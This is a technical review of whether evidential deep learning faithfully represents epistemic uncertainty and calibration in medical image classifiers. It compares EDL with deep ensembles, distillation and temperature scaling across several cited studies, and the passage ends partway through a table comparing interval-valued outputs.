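A faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty should steadily decrease as the number of training images grows, and the distribution over class probabilities should eventually shrink to a single point. Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman formalised these requirements in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), and Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues summarise them in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024).

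### Why labels do not reward honest ignorance

Suppose two doctors look at the same X-ray. One has followed thousands of patients with similar X-rays and knows that half of them had pneumonia. The other has never seen an X-ray like it and considers every pneumonia rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for such patients. Both give this patient a 0.5 probability of having pneumonia.

Now suppose each doctor states a distribution for the unknown rate, and we score it by whether this patient turns out to have pneumonia. The expected score of any distribution depends only on the doctor's probability of pneumonia, which is 0.5 for both. The same distribution therefore has the best expected score for both doctors, although their knowledge is completely different. So no scoring rule based on one label can make an honest report the single best choice for each of them.

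A network trained on one label per image is in this position. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs et al., 2023) develops the general argument and shows that existing losses for this kind of output are not proper scoring rules. Adding a penalty to the loss doesn't help if the penalty, like EDL's, depends only on the network's output and the label.

How much evidence a loss favours depends on whether it averages before or after scoring. Some methods average the Dirichlet distribution into one list of probabilities and then score that list. Evidence of (17, 0, 0) and (179, 9, 9) gives the same average and therefore the same loss, so the loss does not determine the amount of evidence. EDL scores every possible list and then averages the scores, which favours the narrowest distribution and hence no ignorance at all. In both cases, only the penalty can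 keep the evidence at a particular level.

The number of training images does not directly affect that level. If three X-rays look alike and all show pneumonia, the output with the lowest average loss is the same as for 3,000 such X-rays. A real network uses the same weights for all appearances, and common appearances influence those weights more than rare ones, so some link between ignorance and rarity may still emerge even though the loss does not reward it.

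### A target that ignores the amount of data

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the proofs in the 2022 paper wrongly treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as zero, when it is minus infinity. They reach a conclusion similar to the 2022 paper's by another route, which also gives the exact output that training aims for.

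They show that several losses from the EDL literature are the same loss in different notation. If an image has label y, each of these losses pulls the network's Dirichlet distribution towards one with parameters $1 + e_y/\lambda$, where $e_y$ is 1 for the labelled diagnosis and 0 for the others, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its parameters, apart from a normalising term that does not involve the network. Averaging over many images with the same appearance therefore replaces $e_y$ with η, the true share of each diagnosis among them:

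$$\frac{\text{average loss}}{\lambda} = \mathrm{KL}\big[D(p\mid\alpha)\,\|\,D(p\mid 1+\eta/\lambda)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The network cannot affect the constant, so training can only reduce the divergence. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the best possible output for K diagnoses is

$$\alpha_k = 1+\frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{K+1/\lambda}$$

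These formulas do not include the number of training images. With three diagnoses, the ignorance mass is 0.23 when λ is 0.1 and 0.03 when λ is 0.01 for every familiar appearance, whether common or rare, clear or ambiguous. This result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum, conditions under which epistemic uncertainty should vanish.

Shen and colleagues tested this with four methods from this family on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. As they enlarged the training set, accuracy rose but the average epistemic uncertainty on test images stayed almost constant.

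The aleatoric part also depends on λ, although it should be a fixed property of the images. If an appearance is equally common in two diseases, its true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit. The network's estimate under the formula above would be 0.80 bits at λ = 1, 0.94 at λ = 0.1 and 0.99 at λ = 0.01.

### Comparison with retrained networks

Jürgens and colleagues propose a standard for how wide the distribution should be. They argue that a network meant to report epistemic uncertainty should come close to what they call the reference distribution. This is the distribution of probabilities that ordinary classifiers would give for one image if each were trained on a different training set of the same size, drawn from the same population. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on which patients happened to be in the training set.

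Suppose 80% of patients with a certain appearance have pneumonia, and an idealised classifier outputs the share it saw in training. The table compares the spread of its outputs with the spread of the fixed target for two diagnoses.

| Source of the distribution | Similar training images | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifiers | 20 | 0.089 |
| Retrained classifiers | 2,000 | 0.009 |
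| Fixed target, λ = 0.1 | Any number | 0.120 |
| Fixed target, λ = 0.01 | Any number | 0.040 |
| Fixed target, λ = 0.001 | Any number | 0.013 |

A developer could choose λ to match either of the first two rows, but no single value matches both, and a real training set contains both common and rare appearances. Jürgens and colleagues conclude from their theory and experiments that EDL methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully, either in classification or in predicting measurements and counts.

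The reference distribution has limits as a standard, which they partly acknowledge. It changes with the network design, the loss and the optimiser, so they do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty. It can also be narrow and wrong. If every retrained network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.95 on an image that shows tuberculosis, the reference distribution shows no ignorance. An EDL network that gave a high ignorance mass for that image would disagree with the reference but be more useful to a doctor.

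### Evidence without an upper limit

The original EDL loss of Sensoy and colleagues has a further problem. Its penalty masks the correct diagnosis, meaning that it ignores the evidence for it. Hasan and colleagues prove that, as a result, no finite amount of such evidence minimises the loss. If a network outputs c units of evidence for the correct diagnosis and none for the others, the penalty is zero whatever its weight, and the whole loss is

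$$J(c)=\frac{K(K-1)}{(K+c)^2}+\frac{(K-1)(K+2c)}{(K+c)^2(K+c+1)}$$

Both terms, the squared error and the variance, stay above zero for every finite c and approach zero as c grows.

| Evidence for the correct one of four diagnoses | Loss | Ignorance mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.286 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.004 |

The penalty works as intended for wrong diagnoses, since Hasan and colleagues also show that it has a unique minimum at zero evidence. But for an image the network already classifies correctly, the ignorance mass depends on when training stops. The gain from extra evidence soon becomes tiny, so in practice the evidence may stay modest. In their blood-smear networks, an ignorance mass of around 0.2 would correspond to only about 16 units of evidence.

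This seems to contradict Shen and colleagues, whose target always has a finite amount of evidence, because the two papers analyse different penalties. Shen and colleagues write the EDL penalty without the mask, so it also restrains evidence for the correct diagnosis. A calculation for two diagnoses shows that the difference is large, assuming a penalty at full weight (λ = 1), unlimited data and a network that reaches the minimum.

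| Share of patients with pneumonia | Ignorance mass, squared error with masked penalty (original EDL) | Squared error with unmasked penalty | Log loss with unmasked penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 100% | Approaches 0 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Under the original loss, EDL's uncertainty does vanish for appearances that always have the same diagnosis, so the claim that it never vanishes needs a qualification. The cause is continued training, not more images. The original loss makes the ignorance mass follow label ambiguity, which is aleatoric uncertainty, while the log loss makes it a constant chosen by the developer. None of the three columns depends on how many patients the network was trained on.

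### EDL as a detector of unfamiliar images

Defenders of EDL can reply that its ignorance mass only needs to be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues accept that the usual applications, such as OOD detection, need only this relative ordering. Shen and colleagues recommend treating EDL as an OOD detector and explain why it may work as one.

Energy-based detection, an OOD method, scores each image by the sum of exponentials that softmax divides by and then discards. It trains the network to make this sum large on familiar images and small on unfamiliar ones. In EDL, the strength S, the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, has almost the same role. Its target is about 1/λ for familiar images and K, meaning no evidence, for unfamiliar ones. But the original EDL trains without unfamiliar images, so its loss doesn't directly lower the evidence on them.

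When Shen and colleagues lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, OOD detection generally improved. At the smallest value, the target ignorance mass for a familiar photograph is only 0.001. A setting that helps the network separate familiar from unfamiliar images therefore also pushes its ignorance mass close to zero on every familiar image. A developer could still flag images by ranking them by ignorance mass, but a doctor should not read the mass as the share of the answer that is unknown.

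Some variants are designed to lower the evidence on unfamiliar images. For each diagnosis, posterior networks estimate how densely its training images surround a new image in feature space, then multiply that density by the number of those training images. The evidence then resembles a count of similar cases, which is how EDL's supporters usually describe it. But these networks use the same loss, which still pulls the evidence towards the same fixed target. Two such methods were among the four whose uncertainty stayed flat as the training set grew. Shen and colleagues also found that density estimates may work poorly even with a moderate number of features, and that methods trained on unfamiliar images are sensitive to the choice of network. Neither approach clearly outperformed plain EDL losses on real photographs.

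Other researchers have revised the loss or the distribution. Hasan and colleagues cite Re-EDL, which questions several of the usual penalties, and Flexible EDL, which uses a more expressive extension of the Dirichlet distribution. These changes may improve results, but the two-doctor example applies to any loss that compares the output with one label per image.

### Learning ignorance from several networks

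Distillation avoids that problem by training the network on other networks' predictions instead of labels. The developer trains several networks, collects their probabilities for each training image, then trains another to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits them. Suppose five networks give an X-ray pneumonia probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50, which average 0.74. The Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and spread has a strength of about 5.5, which gives an ignorance mass of 0.36. If the networks agreed more closely, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.70, the mean would still be 0.74, but the ignorance mass would be about 0.01.

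Earlier distillation methods imitate a deep ensemble or a network with dropout. Shen and colleagues add Bootstrap-Distill, which imitates a set of networks that are each trained on a different random subset of the training images. The disagreement among these networks approximates the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, so it should shrink as data accumulates, and Shen and colleagues report that it did. On CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, models distilled from an ensemble or from the bootstrap networks detected unfamiliar images better than the classical EDL methods did, and the gap was larger on CIFAR-100.

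Distillation gives up most of EDL's saving in training, because the developer again has to train many networks, although the hospital needs to run only one. The final network also inherits the weaknesses of the networks it learns from. Shen and colleagues assume that, with enough data, those networks will agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. This assumption fails if they all classify an unfamiliar disease, such as tuberculosis, as pneumonia. And because the final network learns the spread of their predictions only on training images, it has to extrapolate to any other image.

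### Do prototype-based classifiers escape?

None of the 16 methods that Jürgens and colleagues list as most important is a prototype-based classifier, so each argument has to be applied to that design separately.

The argument about labels still holds, because a prototype's maximum support and the rate at which support falls with distance are both learned from labelled images. One label per image gives no more information about ignorance here than it does in EDL. The reference distribution is harder to apply because these classifiers output masses, not a distribution over probabilities. But their ignorance mass comes from a single trained network and does not estimate how much the prediction would change if the network were trained on other patients.

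The ignorance mass has a similar weakness, although Shen and colleagues' formula does not apply to it because that formula concerns Dirichlet distributions and a particular family of losses. The mass depends on the distances to the prototypes, their supports and their number, but not directly on how many training images lie nearby. Ten prototypes, each with a support of 0.3, leave far less ignorance than one, and the developer chooses how many to use.

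The theorem of Hasan and colleagues does not apply to this design, because each prototype's support is capped and fades with distance. This is an advantage over EDL for detecting unusual images, provided that the network maps them to features far from the prototypes.

### Testing against the best possible predictor

The theory concerns the size of the ignorance mass, but even a mass of the wrong size could rank images usefully. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) test whether uncertainty scores identify the images on which a model does worse than it needed to. This excess error, which they call regret, is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, which knows the true probability of every class. The two images below show how regret differs from total error under the log loss (the NLL for a single image).

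| True probability of class A | Model's probability | Unavoidable loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 |

The model has a higher expected loss on the first image, but no amount of knowledge would reduce that loss. A score for epistemic uncertainty should be higher for the second image.

Calculating the regret requires the true probabilities, so Paplhám and colleagues used images that many people had labelled and took each class's share of the votes as its true probability. CIFAR-10H has about 50 votes for each of 10,000 photographs. Eight smaller datasets come from the DCIC collection, and APPA-REAL has people's guesses of age from photographs of faces. The score is the area under a risk-coverage curve that uses regret instead of the error rate, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

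The table gives the rank of the evidential network, then the rank of a five-member deep ensemble. The ranks are out of 14 methods on CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL and out of 15 on the other datasets. The networks were trained on the full distribution of votes for every dataset except CIFAR-10H.

| Dataset | Detecting clearly unfamiliar images | Choosing images to label next | Ranking by expected loss | Ranking by regret |
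|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 6, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 7 | 1, 8 |
| Benthic | 5, 8 | 9, 1 | 13, 4 | 13, 3 |
| MiceBone | 8, 6 | 4, 1 | 7, 5 | 6, 5 |
| Pig | 12, 11 | 10, 1 | 10, 5 | 6, 5 |
| Plankton | 13, 3 | 7, 1 | 13, 2 | 12, 3 |
| QualityMRI | 9, 5 | Not tested | 7, 3 | 5, 12 |
| Treeversity#1 | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 13, 1 | 13, 2 |
| Treeversity#6 | 1, 3 | 8, 1 | 13, 4 | 7, 3 |
| Turkey | 9, 11 | 8, 1 | 11, 5 | 6, 3 |
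| APPA-REAL | 1, 11 | 9, 2 | 12, 8 | 10, 11 |

When the unfamiliar images more closely resembled the training data, the evidential network ranked fifth and the ensemble first on CIFAR-10H. On APPA-REAL, the evidential network again ranked fifth, while the ensemble ranked ninth.

The ensemble ranked regret better on seven of the ten datasets. Methods that were good at detecting unfamiliar images were not reliably good at ranking regret. On CIFAR-10H, the methods' order on one task was almost uncorrelated with their order on the other. On Treeversity#1, the evidential network was the best at detection but came thirteenth on regret. These results weaken the case for the common practice of citing out-of-distribution detection results as proof that a method measures epistemic uncertainty.

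The evidential network's first place on CIFAR-10H depends on rescaling, which measures each model against its own regret. Without rescaling, it had the worst area of all 14, at 0.81 against 0.14 for the ensemble. It ranked its own excess errors well but had far more of them. It also fell to thirteenth place when Paplhám and colleagues measured regret with the Brier score. Its aleatoric and epistemic scores ordered the images almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.999, so it hardly separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

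The results favour EDL more clearly when the eight DCIC datasets supply only one label per training image, as most medical datasets do. In that setting, the evidential network had the best regret ranking on seven of the eight. Its average score was 0.59, compared with 0.82 for the ensemble, and its average Brier score was also better, at 0.47 compared with 0.49. These scores are again rescaled, so they show better ranking, not smaller errors. The DCIC and APPA-REAL networks were also trained without EDL's penalty, because giving it any positive weight made the predictions on APPA-REAL collapse to equal probabilities. The results therefore provide little evidence about the full loss of Sensoy and colleagues.

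Votes are an imperfect substitute for the truth, especially in medicine. If every radiologist misses the same tumour, a model that finds it will appear to have high regret. Regret also includes errors from an unsuitable network design or poor training, which more images might not remove.

Only two of the ten datasets are biomedical. MiceBone contains microscope images of mouse bone, and QualityMRI concerns the quality of MRI scans. Neither involves diagnosing a patient. On QualityMRI, the rankings of the methods from two training runs were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02, so the evidential network's lead over the ensemble is little evidence that it is better. The MiceBone ranking was stable, and the evidential network and the ensemble tied at 0.387.

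## Are evidential probabilities better calibrated?

An ignorance mass of the wrong size could still improve the probabilities that a doctor sees. In EDL, the ignorance mass pulls every probability towards an even split. This lowers confidence, which improves calibration if the network would otherwise be overconfident and worsens it if not. Temperature scaling can also lower confidence, so a developer choosing between the two needs to know whether EDL is better calibrated than a temperature-scaled softmax network.

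### A matched comparison on ultrasound

Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, applied the same correction to both kinds of training. They asked whether an elaborate evidential classifier was worth keeping over simpler networks. They assembled two ten-class datasets from public sources. Dataset 1 has 16,520 images of the breast, kidney and liver. Dataset 2 has 4,403 images of the breast, kidney, pelvis, ovary and thyroid.

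All the classifiers start from the same small image network. The full version adds an attention module, four specialised sub-networks called experts, and a gate that controls how much the experts contribute. The simple version replaces these additions with one block and has almost as many parameters (2.41 million against 2.44 million). An experts-only version leaves out the gate and the attention module, and a slim version is a smaller form of the simple one. The researchers trained these networks with either an EDL loss or cross-entropy (the NLL of the training labels), the usual loss for softmax networks.

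Each version was trained ten times, with the same ten random seeds, so that the result would not depend on one lucky run. In each dataset, 65% of the images were used for training, 10% for choosing which epoch's network to keep, 5% for fitting the temperature and 20% for testing. Every trained network, including the EDL ones, had its own temperature. The table shows averages over the ten runs.

| Dataset | Network | Training | Raw ECE | Scaled ECE | Raw NLL | Scaled NLL |
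|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full | EDL | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.437 | 0.427 |
| 2 | Experts only | EDL | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.447 | 0.432 |
| 2 | Simple | EDL | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.457 | 0.443 |
| 2 | Full | Cross-entropy | 0.085 | 0.029 | 0.480 | 0.373 |
| 2 | Simple | Cross-entropy | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.455 | 0.376 |
| 2 | Slim | Cross-entropy | 0.077 | 0.025 | 0.447 | 0.368 |
| 1 | Full | EDL | 0.057 | 0.013 | 0.170 | 0.137 |
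| 1 | Simple | EDL | 0.048 | 0.013 | 0.137 | 0.109 |
| 1 | Simple | Cross-entropy | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.121 | 0.087 |

On Dataset 2, EDL had a lower calibration error than cross-entropy before temperature scaling (0.051 to 0.060 against 0.077 to 0.085) but a higher one afterwards (0.039 to 0.044 against 0.025 to 0.031). Reporting only the raw errors on this dataset would therefore have made EDL appear to improve calibration. On Dataset 1, cross-entropy had the lower error before scaling and a slightly lower error afterwards.

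The two simple networks give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the loss function used for training. On Dataset 2 their raw NLLs were almost equal, at 0.455 and 0.457, so EDL's probabilities were not better overall despite its lower raw ECE. Temperature scaling then reduced the NLL to 0.376 for the cross-entropy network but only to 0.443 for the EDL network. Temperature scaling mainly adjusts the overall level of confidence, so that level was evidently the main problem with the softmax probabilities.

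No other method was clearly more or less accurate than the full EDL network on Dataset 2. The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and then averages over the classes. Scores ranged from 0.778 to 0.790.

Song and colleagues decided in advance that a replacement's scaled NLL could be at most 0.02 worse than that of the full EDL network. All the cross-entropy networks met this standard. The simple cross-entropy network was better than the full EDL network by 0.050 on both datasets. The 90% interval ran from 0.030 to 0.071 better on Dataset 2, and from 0.004 worse to 0.104 better on Dataset 1. These intervals cover variation between training runs, but not between patients. The public sources lacked patient identifiers, so images of one patient may appear in both the training and test sets, which would make every network's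 results look better than they should.

### Referral and unfamiliar organs

The audit also tested how well each network's confidence ranks its errors. On Dataset 2, the AURC was 0.049 to 0.052 for cross-entropy and 0.083 to 0.088 for EDL. On Dataset 1, it was 0.003 for cross-entropy and 0.010 to 0.013 for EDL. Since macro-F1 was similar, most of the difference probably comes from the ranking. These figures use the raw confidences, so temperature scaling does not explain the difference.

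EDL did better on one of the two tests with unfamiliar images, which used 1,669 fetal ultrasound images for Dataset 2. The EDL networks separated these from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.960 to 0.961, compared with 0.936 to 0.948 for the cross-entropy networks. The researchers had decided to reject any replacement whose AUROC might plausibly be 0.03 lower than that of the full EDL network. The full cross-entropy network met this criterion, but the slim and simple ones did not. The interval for the simple network was 0.004 to 0.043 lower.

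For Dataset 1, the unfamiliar images were 2,149 lung scans. The simple cross-entropy network scored 0.933 on this test, and the EDL networks scored 0.930 and 0.920. The researchers therefore recommend the simple network with temperature scaling only for familiar images. Both tests use organs absent from the training data, which are probably easier to detect as unfamiliar than images from a new scanner or of a new disease.

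Only the full networks used an ignorance mass when classifying an image. Their gate reduced the experts' contribution when the ignorance mass was high. In three trained networks, the researchers set the gate to each extreme, using only the experts or only the shared path that bypasses them. The two settings gave different diagnoses for just 1.0% of images. Using only the experts gave a calibration error of 0.047, slightly better than the 0.050 with the gate working normally. This more elaborate use of the ignorance mass therefore brought no visible benefit.

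A final test applied the full EDL networks from Dataset 2 to 648 breast images from Dataset 1. They almost always recognised the organ, but correctly classified the lesion as benign or malignant only 59.5% of the time. Their calibration error was 0.183, and reusing the earlier temperature raised it to 0.194. The test did not include the cross-entropy networks, so it cannot show which method is better.

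### What the audit did not read

Song and colleagues computed every network's confidence by applying a softmax to its logits, even for networks trained with EDL. They therefore tested EDL as a training method, but did not test the probabilities it normally outputs or its ignorance mass.

The difference can be large. Their EDL networks turn each logit $z_k$ into evidence with the softplus function, $e_k=\ln(1+\exp(z_k))$. Rearranging gives $\exp(z_k)=\exp(e_k)-1$, so the softmax confidence is

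$$\pi_k=\frac{\exp(e_k)-1}{\sum_j\left(\exp(e_j)-1\right)}$$

For small amounts of evidence, $\exp(e_k)-1$ is close to $e_k$. The softmax probability of diagnosis k is then roughly the share of the total evidence that supports k. We get the same share by removing the ignorance mass and rescaling the beliefs to sum to one.

Suppose a network with ten classes outputs 1 unit of evidence for a benign breast lesion and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. The ignorance mass is 0.90 and the EDL probability of a benign breast lesion is 0.18, but the softmax probability is 0.95.

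Such an output is close to the one that minimizes their loss, which is a log loss with an unmasked penalty whose weight rises to 1 after ten epochs. At that weight, and ignoring the extra weights for rare classes, Shen and colleagues' formula gives an ideal output of one unit of evidence for the correct class and none for the rest. The ignorance mass would then be 0.91, and the EDL probability of the correct class would be only 0.18 even for the clearest image. Networks saved before the tenth epoch would have had a weaker penalty. Even so, computing the probabilities in the usual EDL way would probably have made these networks look extremely underconfident, so the choice of softmax is unlikely to have put EDL at a disadvantage on calibration. The ignorance mass may or may not have ranked errors or unfamiliar images better than the softmax confidence did.

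### Reported gains for EDL

Other medical studies report that EDL improves calibration, but they compare it with uncorrected softmax networks. Dawood, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Deep Learning Model Calibration Using Evidential Neural Networks And Uncertainty-Aware Training*, trained networks to detect artefacts in cardiac MRI scans, using data from 910 patients. They measured adaptive ECE, which sets its bin widths according to how the confidences are distributed. EDL cut this error from 0.17 to 0.06 in an 18-layer network. In a smaller network, the error stayed at 0.12 with EDL alone and fell to 0.06 only when the researchers added a second loss that penalises confident mistakes and correct answers given with low confidence.

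The same study found the opposite on handwritten digits. The softmax networks had a calibration error of 0.003, while EDL had 0.01 with the larger network and 0.05 with the smaller one. When Dawood and colleagues added enough noise to the digits to reduce the softmax networks' accuracy to about 62%, the softmax calibration error was only 0.01, while EDL's was 0.13 and 0.21. This seems to conflict with their suggestion that calibration suffers when a task is hard enough to need a larger network.

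The amount of training data may be a better explanation. The digit networks trained on 50,000 images, while the cardiac networks trained on roughly 730 patients for 200 epochs. As Guo and colleagues described, a large network can memorise a small dataset and become overconfident. A loss that discourages evidence limits this overconfidence. In the ultrasound audit, EDL's raw advantage likewise appeared only on the smaller dataset (2,864 training images, compared with 10,737 in the larger one). Two studies are not enough to establish the pattern, but if it holds, EDL mainly helps with the kind of overconfidence that temperature scaling also corrects.

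A more recent claim comes from *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* (Mahin and Li, 2026), which combined images with each patient's age, sex and lesion location to recommend whether to take a biopsy. The paper reports an ECE of 0.031 for EDL, although its abstract gives 0.031 as the size of the reduction in ECE. It shows the softmax version's poor calibration in a diagram but does not state its ECE. The softmax version was also less accurate, at 88.7% against 92.4%, and had no temperature scaling. Mahin and Li stopped training when the ECE on held-out images no longer improved, which directly favours well-calibrated networks. They also reported how well DUNEScan, a system that measures disagreement among several networks, classified lesions, but did not report its calibration.

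Their figures also show why EDL can be well calibrated on one task and poorly calibrated on another. The average ignorance mass was about 0.12 for correct recommendations and 0.65 for wrong ones, or about 0.16 overall. With two classes, an average ignorance mass of 0.16 limits the average confidence to 0.92, which happened to be close to the network's accuracy of 92.4%. On blood smears, a similar ignorance mass left EDL badly underconfident because almost every diagnosis was right.

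In general, a network whose average confidence equals its accuracy a must have an average ignorance mass of at most

$$\bar u\le\frac{K}{K-1}(1-a)$$

where K is the number of diagnoses. With four diagnoses and an accuracy of 99%, the limit is 0.013. An accurate EDL network therefore has to report almost no ignorance on familiar images if its probabilities are to be calibrated.

Temperature scaling alone can match many of the calibration improvements credited to new methods. *A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework*, a retinal-scan study that used an ordinary softmax output, applied it and reduced ECE from 0.0785 to 0.0386. The fitted temperature was 0.858, which means the raw confidences were too low, so a method that lowered them further would have worsened calibration.

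*Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks* (2024) notes that ECE is a biased estimate and that five common measures often led to different conclusions about calibration. A gain on ECE without a better NLL or Brier score is weak evidence of better calibration. In the ultrasound audit, the simple EDL network improved on ECE before scaling, but not on NLL or Brier score.

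### EDL against ensembles

Baur and colleagues compared EDL, deep ensembles and temperature scaling on the same chest X-rays. Almost every method had an ECE below 0.04, but EDL's was about 0.4 with both network designs they tried. They advise using EDL with caution.

An error of that size could arise if the networks output very little evidence. Each finding on an X-ray is a separate yes-or-no question, and with no evidence EDL gives both answers a probability of 0.5. If a finding is present in 10% of images, that probability is 0.4 too high. Baur and colleagues do not say whether this happened. They had to adapt EDL to images with several findings and took its settings from earlier experiments on everyday photographs, so a better-tuned version might have a much smaller error. The collapse that Paplhám and colleagues saw on photographs of faces may have been a similar problem.

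| Study | Task | ECE of EDL | ECE of comparison | Temperature-scaled softmax included | Ensemble calibration reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawood and colleagues, larger network | Cardiac MRI artefacts | 0.06 (adaptive) | 0.17 (adaptive) | No | No |
| Mahin and Li | Skin lesions | 0.031 | Not stated | No | No |
| Song and colleagues, Dataset 2 | Ultrasound | 0.039 to 0.044, scaled | 0.025 to 0.031, scaled | Yes | No |
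| Baur and colleagues | Chest X-rays | About 0.4 | Under 0.04 for almost all methods | Yes | Yes |

The only evidential method to outperform an ensemble was a prototype-based classifier, not EDL, tested on the lymphoma scans of Huang and colleagues. The task was to outline tumours, and the ensemble had no temperature scaling either.

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* points out that correcting an ensemble by scaling each member separately before averaging can change the ensemble's answer. Fitting one temperature to the averaged output avoids this. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of work on signals such as heart and brain recordings, recommends deep ensembles with this kind of correction as the standard method, and its authors know of none that consistently does better. None of the studies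 in the table compares EDL with an ensemble corrected in this way.

### How often do studies measure calibration?

Most imaging papers offer no evidence on this question. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that recognises the standard views of a fetus, such as the head or the femur. Only 19 (24%) reported any measure of calibration, and 14 reported how errors fell as the software referred more images. The share reporting calibration is probably lower in ordinary classification papers, because the review included only studies that tried to explain their predictions or measure uncertainty.

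Reporting was little better for commercial products. Only four of the twelve studies of devices that regulators had cleared published the calibration and referral results needed for the device's intended use.

Among the studies that measured calibration, the median ECE was 0.08 on images from the original source and 0.17 on images that differed, for example in the make of the scanner. Eleven studies used temperature scaling, which cut the error by a median of 56%. Deep ensembles had the lowest error in five direct comparisons, though the review does not specify which of these, if any, included EDL.

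Seven of the 78 studies used evidential classifiers. Lundström-Imanov and Günalp nonetheless conclude that evidential learning should become a default choice, along with conformal prediction, a method that outputs sets of possible answers. Their calibration figures support ensembles and temperature scaling more than evidential learning, for which they report no separate calibration result.

### When experts disagree about the label

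Calibration compares probabilities with correct answers, but in many medical datasets the "correct" answer is a majority vote among doctors. Suppose that for each of 1,000 similar moles, seven out of ten dermatologists say melanoma and three say benign. The dataset labels every mole melanoma, so a classifier that predicts melanoma with a confidence of 1 is perfectly calibrated against the votes. But if we asked one randomly chosen dermatologist about each mole, about 300 of the 1,000 answers would be benign, so the calibrated confidence against individual opinions is 0.7.

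Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that temperature scaling can worsen calibration when labels are ambiguous. They built an artificial dataset with three groups of points, one of which had labels split 70 to 30, and recorded only the majority label. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error against the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against individual labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. Because the split group always had the same recorded label, increasing confidence in that label improved the fit, which led to a temperature of 0.62.

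Their remedy keeps the single temperature but fits it to individual opinions instead of votes. They tested it on about 25,000 images of eight skin conditions. The dataset doesn't record individual opinions, so they simulated nine dermatologists per image, who agreed with the recorded diagnosis 75% of the time on average. The results below are for one of their two networks.

| Correction | Temperature | ECE against individual opinions |
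|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.259 |
| Fitted to votes | 1.77 | 0.187 |
| Fitted to one opinion per image | 4.51 | 0.101 |
| Fitted to all nine opinions | 4.42 | 0.098 |

One opinion per image works almost as well as nine because the disagreements average out over many images. A hospital could therefore get most of the benefit by having a different, randomly chosen doctor label each image in the calibration set.

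The simulation simplified real disagreement by making the chance of a dissenting opinion depend only on the diagnosis, so a textbook melanoma was as likely to receive one as a borderline melanoma. The direction of the result is still credible, because Tao and colleagues found the same on everyday photographs, each labelled by about 50 real people. Fitting to those opinions cut the error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

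A probability calibrated to opinions is the chance that a dermatologist would say melanoma, which may differ from the chance that the patient has it. If biopsies showed that 95% of the moles in the example were melanomas, a probability of 0.7 would be far too low. Opinions are a reasonable target for findings that no further test can settle. When a biopsy or follow-up can settle the diagnosis, probabilities calibrated to its result serve the patient better.

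Tao and colleagues did not test EDL, but its original loss handles disputed labels poorly. Ideally, the moles in the example would get a belief of 0.7 in melanoma, 0.3 in benign and almost no ignorance. If the training labels are majority votes, every mole with this appearance is labelled melanoma, and the network's confidence approaches 1. If the labels are individual opinions, the penalty at full weight turns much of the split into ignorance, as it does for any ambiguous appearance.

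## Do interval-valued outputs contain the truth?

An evidential network outputs both a probability and an interval for each diagnosis. The interval is useful to a doctor only if it usually contains the true value. Several other methods output ranges or sets that look similar but have different meanings.

### Four outputs that look alike

Suppose an EDL network outputs 17 units of evidence for pneumonia and none for heart failure or a normal X-ray. The belief interval for pneumonia, from belief to plausibility, is 0.85 to 1.00. The same output also gives a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 0.99, which covers the middle 95% of the Dirichlet's marginal distribution for the probability of pneumonia.

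A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all considered possible, such as every distribution that gives pneumonia a probability between 0.55 and 0.85. A conformal prediction set is a list of diagnoses without probabilities, such as "pneumonia or heart failure".

| Output | What it contains | What it is supposed to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Belief interval | Probabilities of one diagnosis | How far the evidence supports the diagnosis and how far it leaves the diagnosis open, with no claim about frequencies |
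| 95% credible interval | Probabilities of one diagnosis | A 95% chance of containing the true probability, if the Dirichlet distribution is right |
| Credal set | Distributions over all diagnoses | The true distribution is in the set, if the method picks out the plausible distributions correctly |
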